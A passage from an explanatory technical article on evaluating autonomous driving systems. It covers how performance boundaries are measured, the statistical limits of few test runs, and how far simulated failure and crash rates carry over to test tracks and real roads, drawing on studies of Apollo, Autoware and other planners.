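| TransFuser++ | 12 of 12 | 40.6 | 0 of 29 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
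| HiP-AD | 11 of 12 | 39.2 | 0 of 29 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 52.2 | 0 of 29 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 36.1 | 3 of 29 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD almost always stopped for a closed corridor but never waited for a gap in traffic. A tester who had tested them only with parked cars might have concluded that both systems reliably stop when it is unsafe to proceed.

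Decision accuracy can also hide a serious fault, because it averages the rate of clean passes in passable cases and the rate of stops in blocked ones. The third version of PlanT 2.0 passed every passable test case cleanly but never stopped, so it scored 0.50, the same as a car that never moves. When Bulat and colleagues retrained a warehouse robot, its average decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, but it no longer stopped at any blocked gap. In one family of cases left out of the training, it had stopped in all 15 blocked runs before retraining and hit something in all 15 afterward. Any report of the average should also give both rates.

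### How far the labels and intervals can be trusted

Bulat and colleagues chose how much clearance to require, and some corridors they labelled "blocked" are physically passable. PlanT 2.0 drove through the 2.07-metre corridor three times without touching anything. They exclude such runs from decision accuracy. When they relabelled that width as passable and varied the margin, normally half a second, from 0 to 1 second, the expert stayed first, TFv6 second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive last, while the systems in between changed order.

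Three runs per test case is also very few. By the Wilson interval, three clean passes out of three are consistent with a true probability of passing as low as 44 percent. Resampling cannot show this uncertainty because it only redraws results that occurred. The published interval for the third version of PlanT 2.0 is 0.50 to 0.50 only because its runs on each side all ended the same way.

CARLA's variation between runs also affected these results. Bulat and colleagues ran one test case five times with the same seed, and two of those runs used an identical command. The five runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision.

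Evaluating the seven systems took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. Running each test case ten times instead of three would take over 700 hours. Adding a second factor would take even longer, since combining 12 widths with 12 speeds makes 144 test cases.

### What varying one factor leaves out

A boundary measured with one kind of obstacle may not apply to another. SimLingo passed cleanly between the vending machine and the barriers down to 2.44 metres, the narrowest of any system, but needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars, the widest of any. HiP-AD needed more room at the barriers (2.85 metres) than at the parked cars (2.51 metres). A tester therefore could not use a single minimum width for either system to predict how it will handle a different gap, such as one between two skips.

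The logistic curve also assumes that driving gets steadily easier as the factor changes in one direction. TFv6's results with the vending machine and bins did not fit this assumption. It did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs, including runs where nothing stuck out into the lane, and the deepest intrusion was the only one at which it passed cleanly every time. Bulat and colleagues suggest that it was reacting to the clutter. In left turns with varying traffic speed, it collided at long gaps as well as short ones, so the interval for its boundary runs from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, which is most of the range tested.

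Li and colleagues found that some systems failed easier cases after passing harder ones, but they also found many failures near the boundary. All eight systems sometimes misjudged when to switch from waiting to going, and Transfuser did so in 71.5 percent of test cases at junctions with yield signs. A search that tests only near the boundary would find those failures but miss the crashes in easier cases, which occurred in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of the test cases for the manoeuvres affected. Some runs should therefore test conditions that appear easy.

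Combining several factors into one measure of difficulty can reduce the number of runs needed. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade cut-ins from trivial to infeasible by how hard the vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. They set the levels by comparing the required braking with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins. A 10-metre gap closing at 10 m/s and a 40-metre gap closing at 20 m/s get the same grade because both require braking at 5 m/s². But without braking, impact comes after 1 second in the first case and 2 seconds in the second, so a system that reacts slowly could fail the first and pass the second.

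### Earlier searches for performance boundaries

Before Bulat and colleagues compared boundaries across driving systems, researchers had mainly searched for boundaries in order to choose informative tests. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) searched simulated missions of an underwater vehicle for places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in behaviour. His program used earlier results to choose each new batch of tests. On an artificial problem with known boundaries, the share of its 1,000 samples that fell near a boundary was about three times the share for evenly spread sampling. The program did less well when failures also occurred at random locations, because it treated each of these failures as a sign of a boundary.

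When several factors vary, the boundary where violations begin is a surface. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) mapped one in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, for a car approaching slow traffic on a bend. They varied the speeds of both cars and the angle covered by the radar, and used a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the outcome of untested combinations. Two sets of 100 simulations, sampled differently, gave noticeably different surfaces, but the surfaces from sets of 1,000 agreed much better.

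Later methods concentrate runs near the boundary between passing and failing. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) looks for pairs of almost identical situations, one that the system passes and one that it fails. Because tiny variations can reverse either result, it repeats each pair three times and keeps those that show the same split at least twice. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing robots, begins with evenly spread simulations, then runs 10,000 more under conditions where the success rate was between 30 and 70 percent. *ScenePilot* (2026) searches for driving scenarios that are physically possible to survive but close to the limit. It stops at a set distance from that limit, beyond which its search produced almost no failures.

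*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) separates three tasks: finding a failure, locating the boundary where violations begin, and estimating the probability of a violation given how likely each scenario is. A boundary search, like other searches, does not by itself give the violation rate in use.

### Checking that the hazard occurred

As in Apollo's cut-in, the ego vehicle's driving can remove the hazard a test was meant to contain. In a left-turn test, for example, it may approach so slowly that the oncoming car has already gone by. Passing the test then does not show that the system can handle the conflict.

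Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* by adjusting the other cars during the run. If the ego vehicle is late, their program can slow the oncoming car or give its role to one further back. They first check whether the planned encounter took place, then examine the ego vehicle's response for five kinds of failure: a collision with a vehicle, a near-collision, harsh swerving, hitting the roadside, and not returning to normal driving. In tests with two rule-based drivers, their program completed the planned encounter in all six scenario types, while each of three other tools fell short in at least five.

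The extra categories distinguish systems that would score the same on collisions alone. At junctions, SimLingo and TFv6 avoided collisions by evasive manoeuvres, whereas PlanT 2.0 stopped safely and moved on once the way was clear. Rong and colleagues also staged left turns for PlanT 2.0 with times to collision from 0 to 2 seconds, and it succeeded more often as the time increased. They present this as an illustration and do not fit a boundary. Repeating the test at each time to collision and fitting a curve to the results would show how many seconds of warning the system needs.

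## Whether a simulated rate holds on real roads

Even when the planned hazard occurs in a simulated test, a real car may behave differently in the same situation, because its brakes, sensors and the people around it differ from their simulated versions. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes two resulting errors. A false alarm is a failure that happens only in the simulator, while false confidence arises when the simulated car passes a test that the real car would fail.

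A small modelling error can cause false confidence. In the cut-in with an initial gap of 40 metres, the ego vehicle that brakes at 3 seconds avoids the other car by 1.7 metres. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, the gap shrinks by another 2 metres before the vehicle starts to slow, and the cars collide. With an initial gap of 50 metres, the same error would not cause a collision.

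"The simulation matches reality" can mean that simulated failures recur in reality, or that the simulated and real violation rates agree. Either can be true without the other. Suppose somebody could run the same 1,000 test cases in reality and in two simulators:

| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation and in reality | 5 | 30 |
| Fails only in simulation | 25 | 0 |
| Fails only in reality | 25 | 60 |
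| Passes in both | 945 | 910 |
| Simulated violation rate | 3% | 3% |
| Real violation rate | 3% | 9% |

Simulator A gives the right rate, but 25 of its 30 failures are false alarms. If engineers fixed all 30, the simulated rate would fall to zero, but the real rate would fall only to 2.5 percent. Simulator B is better for finding faults because all its failures are real, but its simulated rate is only a third of the real one.

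Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that report all four counts for paired simulated and physical runs. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 235 studies, 107 compare sensor data or perception results, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 report pass-or-fail results or how often the driving system disengaged.

### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, reran simulated failures at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed copy of part of the site in the LGSVL simulator and tested Apollo 3.5 in it, then on a real car at the site. In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates for one to three seconds and walks on. A run is unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian come within 2.5 metres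 of each other.

About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated test cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven test cases for the track and ran them 23 times in total, with a dummy on a motor-driven platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

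The simulator was clearly useful for choosing dangerous test cases, but how often its failures recur is much less certain. Five unsafe runs out of eight give a Wilson interval of 31 to 86 percent. Even that interval assumes the eight runs were independent, although they came from only two test cases.

The results also suggest that a simulator can be good at finding failures but poor at estimating their rate. At a simulated failure rate of 2 percent, 20 of 1,000 test cases would fail and 980 would pass. If 5 in 8 of the failures and 1 in 15 of the passes were unsafe on the track, that would make 12 or 13 unsafe cases among the failures and about 65 among the passes. The real rate would be 7.8 percent, nearly four times the simulated rate, and the simulator would have missed most of the real failures. This calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because 10 of those 15 passes came from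 test cases that the researchers had picked for being close to failure. Still, when failures are rare, even a small share of wrong passes can outnumber the correctly predicted failures.

A test case may be unsafe in simulation and on the track for different reasons. One of the two cases that failed in simulation was also unsafe in two of its four track runs. In one, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy. Fremont and colleagues attribute the other to the planning module, along with three more of the six unsafe track runs. In these four runs, Apollo typically alternated between giving way and going ahead. In the remaining unsafe run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

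The distance rule also causes some confusion. The smallest distance was 2.06 metres in the run with the collision, but 1.58 metres in another run without contact. This can happen because a car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian beside it can be closer to its centre than one touching its front bumper.

Results on the track also varied between runs. In five runs of one test case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, compared with 4.8 in simulation. Part of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To examine the rest, the researchers put the timings from the track back into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. The worst deviation between two paths, measured in metres or seconds, was about 5 to 11 between real and simulated paths and about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. Random variation in the simulator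 therefore explains only part of the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite later studies in which simulated failures again recurred only partially on a physical vehicle. Some researchers use small-scale cars for such comparisons to save money, but a failure that recurs on one may not recur on a full-size car.

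### When simulators disagree

Track tests are slow. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. Repeating a failure in a second simulator takes much less work. The theory behind this check is that a fault in the driving system should show up in both simulators.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators, BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They searched for roads on which the car leaves its lane, then reran a selection of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if it occurred every time. When the search used one simulator, 47 percent of the failures were valid. Their own tool, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours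 roads on which the car fails in both. With MultiSim, 70 percent of the failures were valid.

That improvement may come mostly from filtering. A failure found with one simulator had to recur in two others, whereas a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. If each further simulator confirmed 69 percent of failures, 69 percent would pass one check and 48 percent (0.69 × 0.69) would pass two, almost exactly what Sorokin and colleagues found. Filtering still saves engineers from investigating some false alarms.

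Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that results can agree across simulators and still not match reality. The Udacity and Donkey simulators both use the Unity3D engine and treat the car as a rigid body, so they may share errors.

Failures can differ even more between simulators with different levels of detail. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran each of 592 scenarios once in a fast, simplified simulator and once in a slower, detailed one. They tested Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator was CARLA with simulated lidar, and the simplified one supplied the true positions of obstacles.

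The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 62 to 79 percent of scenarios, depending on the driving system, but nearly all of these results were passes. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios failed in both simulators, which is about 4 to 7 percent of those that failed in at least one. Each scenario ran only once in each simulator, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs.

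SimFusion learns to predict when the fast and detailed simulators will agree, and uses the fast one only for those scenarios. In the same computing time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator. But when Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 percent of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16 percent of the FrenetiX scenarios failed. A developer looking for faults can accept missing some failures in return for finding twice as many. However, missing this many would make an estimated violation rate far too low, and even the detailed simulator only approximates real roads.

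### Comparing simulated and real rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether the rates agree, which they call Risk Estimation Fidelity. It compares two estimates of the probability of failure per scenario, θ̂ᵣ from road tests and θ̂ₛ from simulation. A simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

meaning that the estimates differ by no more than a tolerance ε, with a confidence of at least 1 − α. The difference between them has three parts:

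θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ).

Here θₛ and θᵣ are the true probabilities in the simulator and on the road. The first and last parts are sampling errors, which shrink with more runs. The middle part is the simulator's bias, and only a better simulator can reduce it.

In Zhao and colleagues' invented example, failures are near misses. A vehicle has 17 of them in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 percent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25 percent. The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95 percent. The observed difference is −1.15 points, with a standard error of

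√(0.034 · 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 · 0.9775 / 2,000) = 0.0088,

or 0.88 points. A bell curve centred on −1.15 with this spread has 83 percent of its area between −2 and +2, so the simulator fails. The tester then runs more simulations, and finally improves the simulator:

| Simulator | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
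| Original, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | Just over 95% |

The original simulator's failure does not prove that it is biased, because the difference of 1.15 points is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of road scenarios, so extra simulation does little to reduce it. The confidence rose to 91 percent mainly because the simulated rate happened to move closer to the road rate. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25 percent, even unlimited simulation would have raised the confidence only to 85 percent.

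With the improved simulator, the tester runs 50,000 scenarios and observes 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the simulated rate is about 2.7 to 3.0 percent. Widening it by the 2-point tolerance on each side gives about 0.7 to 5.0 percent for the rate on real roads. Confidence in this wider interval is only 90 percent, because the simulation interval and the certification each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

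The simulation has achieved surprisingly little. The 500 road scenarios alone give a 90 percent Wilson interval of 2.3 to 5.0 percent, which is narrower than the final interval and has the same upper end. This is because, to certify a tolerance of ε at 95 percent confidence, the tester needs enough road data to estimate the road rate to within ε directly. The final interval adds ε on both sides of the simulated one, so it is always wider than the interval from the road data, as long as the bell-curve approximation holds.

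The method could be more useful if the tester applied the certified simulator to something the road tests did not cover, such as the next software version. But the bias would then have to stay the same, which the original comparison cannot show. Repeatedly adjusting the simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios also makes it more likely to pass by chance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be close even when road tests and simulation reveal very different failures, as with simulator A.

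Zhao and colleagues leave out very rare failures, for which the bell-curve approximation no longer works (with no failures, it gives a standard error of zero). A fixed tolerance also becomes meaningless for such failures, because a simulator in which cars never crash is well within 2 percentage points of a true crash probability of 1 in 100,000. A useful tolerance would have to be about as small as the crash probability itself, and by the rule of three it takes 300,000 crash-free road scenarios just to show that the probability is below 1 in 100,000. Simulation was supposed to replace the collection of that road data. Counting near misses instead avoids the shortage of data, but the tester would still have to find out how many near misses correspond to a crash.

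### Autoware in simulation and at Mcity

Liu and colleagues, whose grading of cut-ins appeared in the previous section, tested Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and then on the real site. Their results are easy to misread because the two best-known figures both come from simulation:

| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware, 14 driving skills | Simulation | 6 passed |
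| Autoware, laps in traffic | Simulation | 0.00301 crashes per mile |
| Autoware, laps among virtual cars | Mcity track | Several kinds of crash, no rate |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, 2 driving skills | Mcity track | All 10 test cases passed |

In the test of driving skills, Autoware had to respond to cut-ins, pedestrians, oncoming cars and other common hazards. Each test case ran three times, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided in any run. The eight failed skills therefore differ greatly in how often Autoware collided. It collided in 79 percent of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, but in only 2.6 percent of runs with a left turn across oncoming traffic.

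In a 2025 version of the study, Liu and colleagues also reported 6 passes out of 14, but four of the verdicts were the opposite of those in 2026. In the 2025 version, Autoware failed on cut-ins and on cars drifting over from a neighbouring lane, but passed on left turns and on entering roundabouts. The two identical scores therefore came from different sets of failures, even before any comparison with a real road. This does not show that the software changed, because the researchers had changed some of the test cases.

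Autoware's rate of one crash every 332 miles comes from about 3,500 simulated laps. The surrounding cars made dangerous manoeuvres more often than human drivers do, and the researchers used importance sampling to correct the rate for this. Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021 show 3.00 crashes per million miles for human drivers, or one every 333,000 miles. The claim that Autoware crashes about 1,000 times as often comes from comparing these two rates.

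The researchers checked the traffic model against the Michigan records. Its simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the real rate. This supports the model of how people crash into one another, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react to Autoware, which once stopped in the middle of a junction because it expected a car facing a red light to drive on. Real drivers might avoid a stopped car more reliably than simulated drivers do, which would make the true crash rate lower. The simulation also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so a real vehicle's perception errors could make the rate higher. The factor of 1,000 is so large that Autoware would probably still look much worse than a human driver after both corrections, but the exact figure is not a reliable estimate of its crash rate on real roads.

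On the Mcity track, the real car drove among virtual vehicles, and Autoware again received their true positions instead of having to detect them. The crashes resembled those in simulation. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. These laps tested the real car's motion, but they could not reveal errors in perception or in the simulated traffic. The Tesla used its own sensors in tests with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms, but it runs a different driving system, and ten test cases are too few for a useful failure rate.

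Some simulated failures can be confirmed without a track test. In a small simulated roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around an entering car and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed the fault. Such a fix is good evidence that the defect was real, but it does not show how often the defect would have mattered in traffic.

### Road mileage and official requirements

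A rate as high as Autoware's would be easy to check with real driving. At 0.00301 crashes per mile, the chance of covering 1,000 miles without a crash is only 5 percent. Checking a much safer system takes longer. By the rule of three, it would need a million crash-free miles to support a claim that it crashes no more often than Michigan's human drivers. A commercial fleet can collect that mileage in service, and according to Liu and colleagues, Waymo was carrying passengers in ten US cities by early 2026. Deaths are far rarer than crashes, so comparing fatality rates with those of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of kilometres, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues, and a software update partway through can require fresh evidence. Developers therefore have the most reason to rely on simulation for rare outcomes such as deaths, for which they also have the least road data to check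 the results.

Road crashes can also show whether simulated tests focus on the right situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A simulated test set of only extreme manoeuvres could miss many such crashes.

The new United Nations rules include criteria for judging whether virtual testing tools are credible. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point to UN guidelines on assessing automated driving, known as NATM, which cover how to evaluate such tools. They argue that researchers still have to turn these aims into measurable limits for specific claims, and that the limits should be stricter where false confidence would do more harm than false alarms. For the late-braking vehicle in the cut-in, it would make sense to limit the error in braking delay.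 At 40 metres, an error of 0.1 seconds leaves the verdict unchanged, but 0.2 seconds turns a pass into a collision.
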